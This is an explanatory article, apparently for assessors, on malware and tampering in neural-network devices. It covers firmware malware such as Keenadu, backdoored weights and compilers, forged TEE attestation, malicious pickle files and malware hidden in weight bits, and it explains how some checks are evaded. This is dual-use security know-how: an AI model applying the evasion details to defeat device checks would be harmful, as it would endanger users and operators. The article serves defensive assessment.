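# Malware in the hardware, memory and devices that run a neural network, and why the network cannot be fully assured

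## What runs when a neural network runs, and what has to be checked

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from a large set of numbers, called weights, rather than from instructions that somebody wrote. During training, software feeds the network labelled examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels well enough. The weights usually stay fixed after that. Running the trained network on new data is called inference, and most devices in the field use the network only for this. The usual choice for images is a convolutional neural network (CNN). *SoK*, Potluri and Koushanfar's survey of attacks on neural network hardware, describes a CNN as a network for information with a grid-like structure.

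An engineer who distrusts an ordinary program can read its source code and ask what each line is for. A neural network's weights can't be checked this way, because there may be thousands or billions of them and hardly any means anything by itself. The weights also need software to load them, memory to hold them and a chip to do the arithmetic. These usually come from several different companies, and a malicious change in any of them can alter what the network does or put the device to some other use.

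Suppose a company makes a small camera that recognises traffic signs. It takes colour pictures of 32×32 pixels, and its network has 50,000 weights. These numbers are illustrative and small enough to do the sums by hand.

### One image through the network

Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the picture enters the network as 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The first layer is a convolution. It has 16 filters, and each filter is a block of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights. The software lays a filter over one small patch of the picture, multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it, adds up the 27 products and a learned constant (the bias), and writes down the sum. Then it moves the filter one pixel along and repeats. In symbols, with w for the weights, x for the picture, b for the bias and c for the colour:

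y(i, j) = b + Σ w(u, v, c) · x(i+u, j+v, c), summed over u, v and c.

A simple 3 × 3 filter, for a single colour and with no bias, has −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. Over a patch that is dark on the left (0.1) and bright on the right (0.9), the sum is 3 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 2.4. Over the mirror image of that patch it is −2.4, and over a plain grey patch it is 0. The filter therefore gives a high number wherever the picture goes from dark to bright from left to right. Training produces such filters without anyone designing them.

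The network then applies the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so 2.4 stays 2.4 and −2.4 becomes 0. Without some step of this kind, any stack of layers would reduce to one linear formula. The ReLU lets a network give one answer when a certain combination of features is present and another when it is absent. Stop-sign recognition and backdoors both depend on this ability.

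The camera's network then keeps only the largest value in each 2×2 block, which shrinks the 32×32 grid to 16×16, and repeats the whole process with 32 filters of 144 weights each. This leaves a list of 2,048 numbers. The last layer multiplies that list by 22 sets of weights, one for each type of sign the camera can recognize, to produce 22 scores. If "stop" scores 9.1 and no other sign scores above 2.3, the camera reports a stop sign. The filters and the last layer hold 432 + 4,608 + 45,056 = 50,096 weights, or about 50,000, and processing one picture takes about 1.7 million multiplications.

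Training software normally stores each weight as a four-byte (32-bit) floating-point number, so the camera's model file starts at 200 kB. Before installing the file, the company reduces it to 50 kB by converting every weight to an 8-bit integer, which is called quantisation. If the largest weight is 0.635, the converter can use a step of 0.005 and store each weight as a whole number of steps between −127 and 127. A weight of 0.2317 is 46.34 steps, so it is stored as 46, and the camera computes with 0.230. Nearly every weight changes, by at most 0.0025, so the network in the camera differs slightly from the trained one even when everyone has acted honestly.

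### The device underneath

When someone switches the camera on, a small boot program runs first, often from read-only memory inside the processor. It starts the firmware, the software in the device's own non-volatile memory that starts and controls the hardware. The firmware starts the operating system, which starts the inference software, which copies the model file from flash storage into working memory. Once the model is loaded, the main processor (the host) can put a picture from the image sensor into memory and hand the heavy arithmetic to the accelerator, a chip or part of a chip built to do neural network calculations quickly. The accelerator fetches the weights and pixels, computes the scores and passes them back to the host, where ordinary software decides how to respond to a stop sign.

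Not every device has all these parts. Potluri and Koushanfar's survey covers low-power microcontrollers, graphics processors, systolic arrays and FPGAs. The microcontrollers do one sum after another on a single processor core. Systolic arrays are grids of small multiplying units that read weights and inputs from separate regions of an external memory. FPGAs are chips whose circuit the user can rewire by loading a file.

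ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), a specification from the European telecommunications standards body, groups the parts into a hardware layer, a basic software layer (operating system, chip-level libraries) and an application enabling layer (the deep learning framework and its management tools). It is meant for data centres and edge computing, but makers of embedded devices such as the camera may adapt it. The host (the main processor) and the accelerator each have their own initial boot code, so an assessor has to check how both start.

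Flash memory keeps its contents without power, and in the camera it holds the firmware, the operating system, the inference software and the model file. Working memory, which loses its contents without power, consists of DRAM, the large memory usually outside the accelerator, and SRAM, the small fast buffers on the chip. The camera keeps its weights in DRAM while it runs, although at 50 kB they would fit entirely on many chips.

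DRAM doesn't lose its contents immediately when the power is cut. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025), a review of attacks on accelerators and defences against them, describes an attack on a commercial edge device in which the attacker chilled the memory to make its contents last longer, restarted the device abnormally and read out the network. The review also mentions accelerators that store weights in non-volatile cells, which keep their contents when switched off. A quick reset that never cuts the power may also leave the contents of DRAM intact.

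### Four things that go by the name of malware

People use "malware" to mean almost anything bad inside a computer. In a device like the camera, this leads to mistakes, because a tool that finds one kind of problem can miss another.

Strictly speaking, malware is malicious code that a processor executes. If a camera's firmware contains an extra routine that sends pictures to a stranger, that routine is malware, whatever the neural network is doing.

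A payload is the harmful content that an attacker stores or delivers, whether or not it can run. An attacker could write the bytes of a malicious program into the least important digits of many weights. The camera would still read signs much as before, because the inference software would use the altered weights as ordinary numbers, and their values would have changed only slightly.

Weights can also encode a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen input pattern or condition, called a trigger. The camera might read every ordinary stop sign correctly but read one with a small yellow square on it as a speed limit. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the standard method in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The attacker adds a pattern to some of the training examples and later adds the same pattern to any input they want the network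 to get wrong. The network's file contains no malicious program for a virus scanner to find.

The last kind is hardware that alters the computation. A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit, made during design or manufacture. It can corrupt a network's calculations even when nothing is wrong with the weights.

| | Where can it be stored? | Can it act alone? | Does it survive a restart? |
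|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code | In flash, or only in DRAM while it runs | Yes, once a processor starts executing it | Yes from flash; no if it was only in DRAM and the power went off |
| Inert payload | In any file, including the model file | No; another program has to extract it and run it | Yes, if the file is in flash |
| Backdoored weights | In the model file and in its working copy in DRAM | No; inference software has to run the network, and the trigger has to appear | Yes, if the model file carries the backdoor |
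| Altered hardware | In the circuit itself | Yes, given power, though most designs wait for a rare event | Yes; reloading software does not touch it |

The weights row needs a qualification, because an attacker may leave the model file alone and change only the copy in DRAM, for instance by flipping bits (turning a stored 0 into a 1, or the reverse). Lee and colleagues point out that one such change can affect every later picture if nothing detects it, since accelerators that only do inference don't normally update their weights. In the camera, the change lasts until the software loads a fresh copy from flash, and someone who examines the device after that may find nothing wrong.

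The table's rows also overlap more than they appear to. On an FPGA, a file defines part of the circuit, so an attacker can change the circuit by replacing the file, without access to the factory. Malware on the host can rewrite the weights and then delete itself. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) built a backdoor that a malicious compiler inserts while translating the network into machine code, so the trained weights, the training data and the network's design are all clean.

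### Three questions for the assessor

An assessor has to answer three questions to decide whether the camera is trustworthy, and answering one does not settle the other two.

1. Is there malicious code on the device?
2. Does the device compute the function that somebody approved?
3. Does that approved function contain hidden behaviour?

Three bad cameras could fail in different ways. The first reads every sign correctly but also sends its pictures to a stranger, so it fails only on the first question. The second has no malicious code, but its accelerator gets certain multiplications wrong, so it fails on the second question. The third has genuine firmware, a chip that works correctly and exactly the model file the camera's maker approved, but the company that trained the model put the yellow-square backdoor in it. The third camera passes on the first two questions because it runs the file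 correctly, and the backdoor is part of the file.

Answering the second question means comparing two functions. The reference model, f, is the copy of the trained network that somebody examined and approved. The deployed model, g, is the function the finished device actually computes, with its own number format, compiler and chip. Ideally g(x) = f(x) for every picture x, but if f is the 32-bit network and g the 8-bit one, quantisation makes some outputs differ, so the assessor has to say in advance what counts as agreement. One reasonable rule is that both must pick the same sign whenever the reference model's top score exceeds its second-highest by more than a stated margin. A very strict rule will fail devices that nobody has tampered with, but the more disagreement a rule allows, the more an attacker can change without being detected.

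Testing the network on every possible picture would settle the question, but it is impossible because there are too many. Even the simple camera in this example, which records 3,072 values of 8 bits each, can produce 2^24,576 different pictures, a number with more than 7,000 digits.

Published guidance tends to cover only part of the problem. Each document's limits are sensible for its purpose, but an assessor has to answer for the whole camera. NIST's taxonomy covers attacks on the learning itself and treats attacks on the underlying platform as ordinary cybersecurity. Lee and colleagues concentrate on the accelerator and refer readers elsewhere for the security of the host processor and for trojans in the trained model. ETSI says a platform *shall* have secure boot, which checks startup software before running it, but only that it *should* support checking a model's integrity before inference.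 A maker could therefore meet every mandatory requirement in these two clauses and still ship a device that starts from verified firmware and then loads weights without checking their integrity.

### Who could have tampered with it

Possible attackers can be sorted by what they can reach, since that determines where any traces would be. Clifford and colleagues mapped the route from raw training data to a running model and marked 24 places where an attacker could insert a backdoor, including the data, the trained weights, the quantisation step, the compiler, the operating system and the hardware. They also marked 24 places where a defender could look. They concluded that some backdoors can be detected reliably only at the stage where the attacker inserted them.

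The model supplier trains the network or sells one ready-made, so it controls the weights and often the data. It is therefore well placed to plant a backdoor in the weights. NIST notes that model suppliers may also add malicious code to the model, so a model file can carry ordinary malware too. To use a data-poisoning backdoor, the attacker must later present the trigger to the network. That would be difficult with many systems, but with a traffic-sign camera the attacker only needs to put a sticker on a sign.

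The toolchain supplier provides the compiler, the quantisation tool and the libraries. Clifford and colleagues describe three ways to attack through the toolchain: offering a model already compiled, offering a compiler as a finished program that few users will audit, or contributing a new component to an existing compiler and hoping that reviewers only test whether it works. They cite a case from December 2022, when a malicious dependency got into PyTorch, a framework with more than 15 million downloads in a month. An assessor cannot detect such attacks by inspecting the weights before compilation.

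"Chip maker" includes more than the company whose name is on the package. Lee and colleagues describe a supply chain in which designers buy circuit blocks from third parties and outsource fabrication, and someone at any of these stages could add a hardware trojan.

The device maker assembles the camera, writes or commissions the firmware and installs the model. If the camera accepts only software with a valid digital signature, the device maker normally holds the signing key, and anyone who steals it gains much of the maker's power over the camera. A dishonest device maker can defeat most checks that rely on the camera's reports about itself.

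A co-tenant is someone whose software shares the hardware. The camera might run a second application from another company, or send difficult pictures to a shared, rented accelerator in a data centre. Co-tenants don't need physical access to the device, because some attacks work through the shared memory or power supply. ETSI therefore requires platforms to keep each tenant's accelerator resources separate.

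Given time and equipment, a person with physical access can also replace the flash chip, read or change the data passing between the DRAM and the accelerator, or use a debugging port that the factory left open (ETSI says that makers shall disable such ports after manufacture). The camera hangs on a pole beside a road, so such an attacker is plausible.

An intruder who arrives over the network starts with none of these positions and tries to gain one, usually through a flaw in the operating system or another program on the host. Lee and colleagues warn that an intruder with full administrator rights on the host may be able to access the data the host sends to the accelerator without attacking the accelerator itself.

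## Checking the firmware of the device

Some devices, including some that run neural networks, already have malware in their firmware when criminals sell them. *Divide and conquer*, by the security company Kaspersky, traces malware called Keenadu to the firmware of Android tablets from several brands. Someone had added a malicious library to the firmware's source code, apparently disguised as a component from the chip maker MediaTek. The build tools then linked it into a system library that every Android app loads, so a copy of Keenadu started inside every app on the tablet. On some devices, part of Keenadu was in the face-recognition service, which holds the trained networks for unlocking the screen. Kaspersky counted 13,715 users who had encountered Keenadu or one of its modules, which also turned up in ordinary apps. In late February 2026, Sophos analysts were also finding Keenadu on Android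 devices.

BADBOX 2.0 is a network of millions of hijacked devices, including TV streaming boxes, projectors, digital picture frames and car entertainment systems, according to the FBI's *Home Internet Connected Devices Facilitate Criminal Activity* (2025). It is much larger than the original BADBOX, which researchers identified in 2023 and HUMAN Security observed on about 74,000 devices. According to Claremont Graduate University (2025), some devices already have the newer malware when they are sold, some download it from the attackers' server when the owner first switches them on, and some get it from an app in an unofficial store.

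### What a restart removes

Mirai, which took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers in 2016, ran only in working memory. Restarting a device removed it, although a camera that still had its factory password could be reinfected within minutes. VPNFilter, which had infected about 500,000 routers and storage devices by 2018, wrote a small first part to flash storage. A restart cleared the parts that did the damage, but the first part could then download them again. LoJax, which the security company ESET found in 2018, wrote itself into the flash chip that holds a PC's boot firmware, so replacing the hard disk didn't remove it.

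BADBOX 2.0 also survives a factory reset, according to ThaiCERT's *“BADBOX 2.0” Malware Found Pre-Installed in Android-Based IoT Devices, Spreads Globally* (2025). A factory reset erases the owner's data and settings but leaves the system software unchanged. Keenadu is just as hard to remove. Kaspersky warns that a tablet won't start without the infected library, so the owner has to replace the whole firmware.

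Cutting the camera's power destroys the evidence of an infection like Mirai, so an assessor who suspects one should record the network traffic and, if possible, copy the working memory before switching the camera off.

### Controllers underneath the operating system

Many larger networks run on servers, which contain a second computer called the baseboard management controller (BMC). It sits on the main board and lets staff restart, repair and update the machine remotely. It has its own firmware and works even when the operating system is off, as *Critical authentication vulnerability discovered in Cisco Server Management module* explains of Cisco's version. On some servers, the BMC can read and write the main memory directly without the operating system detecting it.

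In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, the BMC software that AMI supplies to several server makers. An attacker could disguise a request from outside as one from the server itself and gain full administrative access without a password. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMI had released patches by 11 March and that there was no evidence of attacks. In June the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. But attackers had reached these controllers earlier. An article reposted on longform.social mentions iLOBleed, a malicious implant in HPE's controller that researchers reported in 2022.

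Eclypsium sells firmware security tools, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but its main technical point is sound. Antivirus software runs on the server's operating system, and the BMC runs underneath that system.

Supermicro's BMC flaws are in the signature check. In January 2025 the company patched a fault that let a malicious firmware image pass validation. Ivanov (2025), of the security company Binarly, reported in September that his team had bypassed the patch. They had also found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products that let them bypass the controller's root of trust, the component that has to be trusted because nothing beneath it checks it. Supermicro issued another fix, and Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* describes a way around that one as well. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) is the third instalment in this account. Binarly demonstrated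 these attacks, but there is no sign that criminals have used them. The CISA assessment reproduced in GCVE (2025) lists exploitation of one of the September flaws as "none".

In 2026, Cisco disclosed a flaw in the password-change function of its management controller. The flaw could give a remote attacker administrator access. The article on longform.social reports that Cisco knew of no attacks that used it.

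The road-sign camera has no BMC, but its Wi-Fi module, image sensor and accelerator may each run their own firmware, which the camera's operating system may be unable to inspect.

### Changing the result and leaving the model file alone

Suppose malware runs on the camera's main processor with full rights. The model file in flash is identical to the approved one, so any check of that file passes. The malware can still control the network's inputs, its outputs and the copy of the weights in memory.

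Malware can overwrite each new camera picture in memory with a stored picture of a speed-limit sign. The network will then correctly report a speed-limit sign while the camera is facing a stop sign. The malware can also swap the network's scores for "stop" and "speed limit" before the next program reads them.

The weights are equally exposed once the software has loaded them. If malware swaps the last layer's 2,048 one-byte weights for "stop" with those for "speed limit", along with their biases, it changes about 4,100 bytes, or 8% of the network, and the camera mistakes each sign for the other every time. The malware can then restore the original values before anyone checks. In *DeepAttest* (2019), Chen, Fu and colleagues planned for attackers like this, who replace a whole network in memory or alter selected blocks of it.

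Kaspersky found that Keenadu's operators mainly used it for advertising fraud, and reported no tampering with face recognition. But code running inside the face-recognition service could probably reach the networks in that service's memory, so the tablets' owners depended on the attackers choosing not to tamper with those networks.

Keenadu also shows why watching a device for a while isn't enough. Its operators' server sent no harmful modules until two and a half months after activation, so a laboratory that studied a new tablet for a month would have received none. Kaspersky's analysts obtained the modules by sending the server a false activation date. The malware also stopped if the tablet's language and time zone were Chinese, and one module checked whether it was running on a simulated device.

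### Reading the device from outside

The assessor starts by listing every component that has its own firmware. For the camera, this means the boot program in the processor, the main firmware, the operating system, the accelerator's boot code, the Wi-Fi module, the image sensor and perhaps a chip that manages the power supply. The assessor notes who supplied each one, which version it runs, who can update it and what checks it at start-up. The maker's parts list helps, but someone should open the case and compare the list with the chips on the board.

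The next step is to compare each firmware image with the vendor's official version, usually with a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing even one byte of the file changes the fingerprint. A digital signature also shows that someone with the vendor's private key approved that exact file.

If the assessor copies the firmware through the camera's operating system, and malware controls that system, the copy may be a clean file that isn't the one in use. Connecting a reader directly to the flash chip while the processor is off is safer, but it takes equipment and skill, and it may ruin the camera. It also doesn't always work, because some devices encrypt their flash, and many small processors have flash inside the package with a lock against reading. Some regions of the firmware hold settings that legitimately differ between cameras,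 so the assessor has to compare region by region.

This comparison catches changes made after the vendor built the firmware, such as the insertion of LoJax, but it would have missed Keenadu. Kaspersky found Keenadu in the official firmware files that the tablet maker Alldocube publishes, so an infected tablet would have matched the vendor's copy. Comparing the infected library with the original Android code exposed the malware, because a routine for writing log messages contained one extra function call.

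An assessor can make the same comparison for any part of the firmware that comes from open-source code. For closed code, comparing successive versions sometimes helps. One Alldocube model, the iPlay 50 mini Pro NFE, had clean firmware when it came out in November 2023, but Kaspersky found Keenadu in every later version up to May 2024. If a new version adds a library without explanation, the assessor has good reason to ask the maker about it.

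Watching network traffic costs much less. Alldocube's customers had noticed their tablets looking up strange internet addresses that turned out to belong to Keenadu's servers. The FBI also lists unexplained traffic as a warning sign of BADBOX 2.0, but cautions that no single sign proves an infection. An assessor can run the camera for some weeks through a router that records every connection. This won't reveal malware that never contacts anyone or that hides its messages in the camera's normal traffic.

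### Following the camera's boot chain

The remaining checks concern what the camera does each time it starts. With secure boot, each stage verifies the signature of the next and stops if the signature is wrong. With measured boot, each stage records the fingerprint of the next for someone to examine later, then starts it whatever the fingerprint is.

An assessor can test secure boot on a spare camera by changing one byte of the firmware and confirming that the camera no longer starts. The assessor can also try installing an old version with a genuine signature. Old firmware often has known flaws, and its signature stays valid, so a well-designed device has rollback protection: it keeps a version counter that can only go up and doesn't start anything older. Rollback protection can also block a return to clean firmware. For a time, the only clean firmware for the NFE tablet was the oldest version,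 so rollback protection would have kept owners on the infected ones.

Measured boot depends on a small protected register. Software can't write a chosen number into it. It can only submit a fingerprint, which the hardware mixes with the number already there. Real devices generally do this with a hash function such as SHA-256:

new value = SHA-256(old value followed by the fingerprint)

In a made-up example with four-digit numbers, the register starts at 0, and each update multiplies its value by 37, adds the new fingerprint and keeps the last four digits. The camera's boot ROM submits the fingerprint of the firmware, the firmware submits that of the operating system, and so on up to the model file. If the firmware's fingerprint is 4182 and the operating system's is 7305, the register first becomes 4182 and then 2039, the last four digits of 37 × 4182 + 7305 = 162,039.

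Now suppose an attacker has changed the operating system, so that its fingerprint is 1846 instead of 7305.

| Stage | Genuine fingerprint | Register | Fingerprint with altered system | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 4182 | 4182 | 4182 | 4182 |
| Operating system | 7305 | 2039 | **1846** | 6580 |
| Inference software | 2918 | 8361 | 2918 | 6378 |
| Model file | 6640 | **5997** | 6640 | **2626** |

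The inference software and the model file are genuine in both cases, but with the altered system the register ends at 2626 instead of 5997. The firmware submitted the altered system's fingerprint before starting that system, and the altered system can't undo that submission.

With this simple rule, however, the altered system could avoid detection, because it is already running when the model file's fingerprint is due. If it submits 11 instead of 6640, the rule gives 37 × 6378 + 11 = 235,997, which leaves the expected 5997 in the register. SHA-256 prevents this because nobody knows a better way to find such a number than trying about 2^256 of them.

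To request attestation, the assessor's computer sends the camera a random number. Protected hardware in the camera signs the register's value together with that number, using a private key that never leaves the chip. The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old report. The assessor verifies the signature and compares the value with the one that approved software would produce. Every legitimate update changes the expected value, so someone must keep the list of good values current for as long as the camera is in service.

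A correct value shows only what the camera loaded when it started. The register stays at 5997 if malware arrives an hour later through a flaw in a network program, or if malware swaps two sets of weights after loading.

### When the boot checks pass on a bad device

Keenadu would have passed secure boot, because Kaspersky found valid signatures on all the Alldocube images it examined, including the infected ones. Kaspersky concluded that the attackers very probably inserted their code while the firmware was being built. Breaking into the update server alone wouldn't have let them sign the infected images, because that server shouldn't hold the signing key. Measured boot would have recorded the infected library accurately, but the measurement would have matched the vendor's list, because the vendor would have computed that list from the same infected firmware.

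Attestation also misses components outside the chain. If the image sensor has its own firmware and no stage measures it, an attacker can make the sensor deliver false pictures, and the register will still end at 5997. To interpret even a good attestation report, the assessor therefore needs an inventory of the components and should mark which ones contribute to the signed value. Evidence about the others has to come from reading their flash or from the supplier, and sometimes there will be none.

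The root of trust can also be faulty. In 2019 the security company Red Balloon published Thrangrycat, an attack on a Cisco component that checked the boot firmware of routers and other equipment. The component was an FPGA, and the file that defined its circuit was stored in unprotected flash memory. An attacker who already had full rights on the router could edit the file and turn the check off permanently. Binarly later bypassed Supermicro's root of trust too.

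Many cheap microcontrollers have no protected boot. They run whatever code is in their flash without checking it, so they have no component that can be trusted to sign a report. If the camera used such a microcontroller, the assessor would have to rely on reading the flash, on seals and locks that keep people away from the circuit board, and on trust in whoever installed it. This evidence would be out of date as soon as someone had a chance to open the case or send an update.

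### Forged reports from genuine chips

Larger processors often have a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that runs programs in encrypted memory. It is designed to stop even someone with full control of the operating system from reading or changing what happens there. A TEE can sign attestation reports, which let a customer who rents a server check that their program is running in a TEE.

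In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed how to forge those reports. They built a device that fits between a server's memory module and its socket and records the data passing through. It cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000. They assembled it from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

The recorded data was encrypted, but Intel's and AMD's server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same bytes, so an observer can tell when a value repeats without knowing what it is. When the processor signs something, it looks up entries in a table, and which entries it looks up depends on the secret key. Chuang and colleagues matched each lookup to an entry they had already seen in encrypted form, and so recovered the key a few bits at a time. They extracted a key from a fully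 updated Intel machine and could then sign any report they liked.

They could then run programs with no protection and still pass attestation. They did the same with graphics processors by presenting an Nvidia attestation report from another computer as their own, and ran a language-model application outside any TEE while the checks passed. A valid report from a rented accelerator may therefore only show an assessor that a genuine accelerator exists somewhere.

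The attack needs physical access and control of the operating system, so a dishonest data-centre operator could carry it out but an intruder on the network couldn't. The chip makers don't promise protection against such an attacker. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that the company plans no fix, because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel told the researchers that an update couldn't change the encryption on existing processors. Some services have started to check where a machine is, or to accept only particular processors in buildings they trust. Much of the protection then depends on the building's physical security instead of the chip. The road-sign camera doesn't use these server chips, but nobody can promise physical security at the roadside.

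Running a neural network inside a TEE is also slow. *Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Systems via Hardware/Software Co-design* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2023) reports that running the whole network inside a TEE took 12.34 times as long on average as running it without protection. The DeepAttest system avoids this by using the TEE only to check the weights. Before delivery, the device maker retrains the network slightly so that certain weights carry a hidden fingerprint specific to the device. The TEE extracts the fingerprint when the network starts, and again when a timer fires or the operating system reports a change in memory. If the fingerprint doesn't match, the device stops the network. The checks added 0.7% to the running time of VGG16 and 1.9% to that of MobileNet, both image networks.

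DeepAttest could catch some changes that measured boot misses, because it checks the network again after loading. But the marked layers held only 10% to 13% of each network tested, and the fingerprint depends on averages over many weights. The tests in the 2023 paper added random noise to the marked layer, which is a poor substitute for an attacker's careful changes to a few weights. Chen and colleagues designed the system to stop customers from running unauthorised networks, so a backdoored network that the maker has marked will pass. They also acknowledge that an attack on the TEE could leak the fingerprint and let someone forge it.

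### Listening to the processor

All the checks so far rely on the device's own hardware or on opening the case. A processor gives off faint radio signals that change with the instructions it executes. In *Malware Detection in Embedded Systems using Neural Network Model*, Khan, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues used an antenna to detect malware from these signals without touching the device.

They first recorded a device they knew was clean and trained a small neural network on the recording. The network learned to predict the signal's strength at any moment from the samples just before and after it. They then pointed the antenna at the device under test. Unfamiliar code produces an unfamiliar signal, so the predictions get worse, and the system raises an alarm when the error stays above a threshold. The system needs no examples of malware and no access to the source code.

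On a simple processor built in an FPGA, the method caught every test attack that encrypted memory or flooded a network with traffic. It raised no false alarms and worked from up to 3 metres away. It also detected a change to a program that ran for only about 5 microseconds, with an AUC of about 0.99, meaning that a stretch with the change looked more suspicious than a clean one about 99 times in 100. The method also caught every attack on a Linux board with a 1 GHz processor and on a syringe pump. An earlier system for industrial controllers, which Khan and colleagues compare with theirs, had a false alarm rate of 33%.

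The detector needs a clean reference device, which is a serious limit. If every tablet of a model leaves the factory with Keenadu, the reference tablet has it too, and the detector learns the malware's signal as part of normal operation.

A score of 0.99 is also less impressive on a device that runs all year. One second contains 200,000 stretches of 5 microseconds, so a detector that gave a false alarm on one clean stretch in a million would raise one every five seconds. Filtering reduces false alarms but makes very short attacks harder to detect. Replacing one picture in the camera could be such an attack, since it requires copying only 3,072 bytes. That takes about 1,500 instructions if the processor moves four bytes at a time, or roughly 1.5 microseconds at 1 GHz.

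Altered weights would probably be even harder to detect this way. The camera does the same multiplications in the same order whatever the weights are, so no unfamiliar code runs after the change. The different numbers may affect the signal slightly, but Khan and colleagues tested the method on changes to what a processor executes. The method suits a device that does one repetitive job, with an antenna nearby and a trusted identical device to learn from. A hospital might manage that for its syringe pumps, but it would be expensive for thousands of cameras beside busy roads.

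## Checking the model file and its conversion for the device

Measured boot can confirm that the camera loaded the approved model file, but someone must first decide whether to approve the file. Loading it may run malicious code, or its weights may contain a hidden payload. A file with neither problem can still become unsafe when the company converts it for the camera.

### Files that run code when they load

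Many Python programmers save their networks with pickle, a built-in tool that can store almost any object. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding the object, and a small interpreter in the loading software carries them out. One kind of instruction makes the interpreter fetch and call a Python function. Legitimate files use this to rebuild complicated objects, but an attacker can choose a function that runs commands on the computer. These commands run while the file is loading, before the network processes any pictures.

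*The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports that PyTorch adopted pickle as its official format in 2018 and that most developers still use it. It also mentions numerous malicious repositories on Hugging Face, a public site where people share trained models. *ShadowPickle* (2026) cites press reports from 2024 of more than 100 malicious models on the site and describes further ways to evade the scanners that look for them.

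The engineer who downloads the trained network and converts it might load a pickle file, though the camera itself probably never would. Malware on that engineer's computer could reach the quantiser, the compiler and perhaps the signing key, and could then alter every camera the company ships. The attackers behind Keenadu very probably got in at the same stage, while the firmware was being built.

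Hugging Face and several security companies offer scanners that search pickle files for dangerous function calls. Most work from a list of forbidden functions, but Python has too many functions for such a list to be complete. Liu, Meng and colleagues found 133 functions in common libraries that do something dangerous indirectly, and the best of four scanners missed 89% of them. They also found 22 routes by which five widely used libraries load a pickle, often from inside an archive or a compressed file. The scanners missed 19 of these routes completely. The team reported its findings to the developers, who may have closed some of these gaps since.

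Another kind of scanner loads the file and monitors what the file does. *PickleBall* (2025) describes a test in which a scanner of this type recognised a malicious call only after the call had run. An assessor should therefore use such a scanner only on an isolated computer that can be wiped afterwards.

It is simpler to refuse pickle files and use the safetensors format, which stores only weights and has no instructions for the loader to execute. A short header lists each block of numbers with its name, type, shape and position, and the numbers follow. An assessor can also predict the file's length. The camera's network has 50,096 weights and 70 biases at 4 bytes each, so the file should contain the header and 200,664 bytes of numbers.

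A supplier who has only a pickle file can convert it to safetensors, but this requires loading the pickle, which is best done on the isolated computer. A bug in the safetensors loader could still let an attacker in, as with any file format. Many suppliers also deliver Python scripts with the weights to define the network's layers, and a safe weights format doesn't protect against a malicious script.

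### Data hidden in the weights

A 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets its rough size, and 23 for the fraction, which sets its exact value within that range. The camera's weight of 0.2317 is 1.8536 × 2^−3. Overwriting the last of its four bytes changes it by less than 0.000004, and overwriting the last two changes it by less than 0.001. The company already accepts changes of up to 0.0025 when it quantises the network. An attacker could therefore hide two bytes in each of the camera's 50,000 weights, 100 kB in total, with hardly any effect on the camera's answers.

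Using three bytes of each weight raises the capacity to 150 kB. But the third byte includes the last bit of the exponent, so a weight of 0.2317 could become anything from 0.125 to almost 0.5. A large network may have enough spare weights to work despite these changes, but the camera's network probably doesn't.

Researchers have tried this on much larger networks. In *StegoNet*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020) hid 12.75 MB of malware in ResNet-50, a 96 MB image network. Its accuracy went from 75.2% to 74.7%, which is within the error of their test. In *EvilModel*, Wang, Liu and Cui (2021) overwrote three bytes in each weight they chose and fitted 36.9 MB into a 178 MB AlexNet, another image network. They kept the loss of accuracy within 1% by retraining the layers they hadn't used, though the network had only the easy task of telling ten kinds of clothing apart. When they filled a whole layer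 without retraining, accuracy fell to about 10%, no better than guessing. *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023) reports large capacities from a simpler method, which overwrites the lowest bits of all the weights in a layer without first looking for unimportant ones.

Small networks with 8-bit weights have much less room for hidden malware. If an attacker used the lowest two bits of every weight in the camera's finished file, the payload could be 12.5 kB, which is enough for the smallest malware sample that Wang and colleagues used (6 kB). But each weight could then change by up to three steps, or 0.015, which is six times the largest rounding error. Liu, Liu and colleagues hid a payload in the low bits of an 8-bit version of MobileNet, a network for phones. The payload was less than a tenth of the size of the file, but accuracy fell from 70.9% to 0.2%, a drop that an ordinary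 accuracy test would have revealed.

Virus scanners rarely detected the hidden malware in either study. Liu, Liu and colleagues used 37 scanning engines. Between 62% and 92% of them recognised the malware when it wasn't hidden, but at most one of the 37 flagged a network that contained it. Wang and colleagues used 58 engines, and none raised an alert. The survey *Stegomalware* (2021) also concluded that the anti-malware tools of the time couldn't detect payloads in networks. Those tools look for known sequences of bytes, and spreading a program over thousands of weights breaks up those sequences.

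Statistical tests designed to find data hidden in images did somewhat better. They detected some of the StegoNet files in which the payload replaced the lowest bits of the weights, but worked less well than they do on images. Their results were close to chance on the three more careful hiding methods.

### Why a hidden payload needs help

The hidden malware bytes can't run until another program collects them, puts them in order and starts the result. Wang and colleagues assume that such a program is already on the target. An attacker who can run programs on the device could download the malware directly, so hiding it in a neural network mainly helps the attacker avoid notice. A new model file looks like a routine update, whereas downloading an unfamiliar program might set off an alarm.

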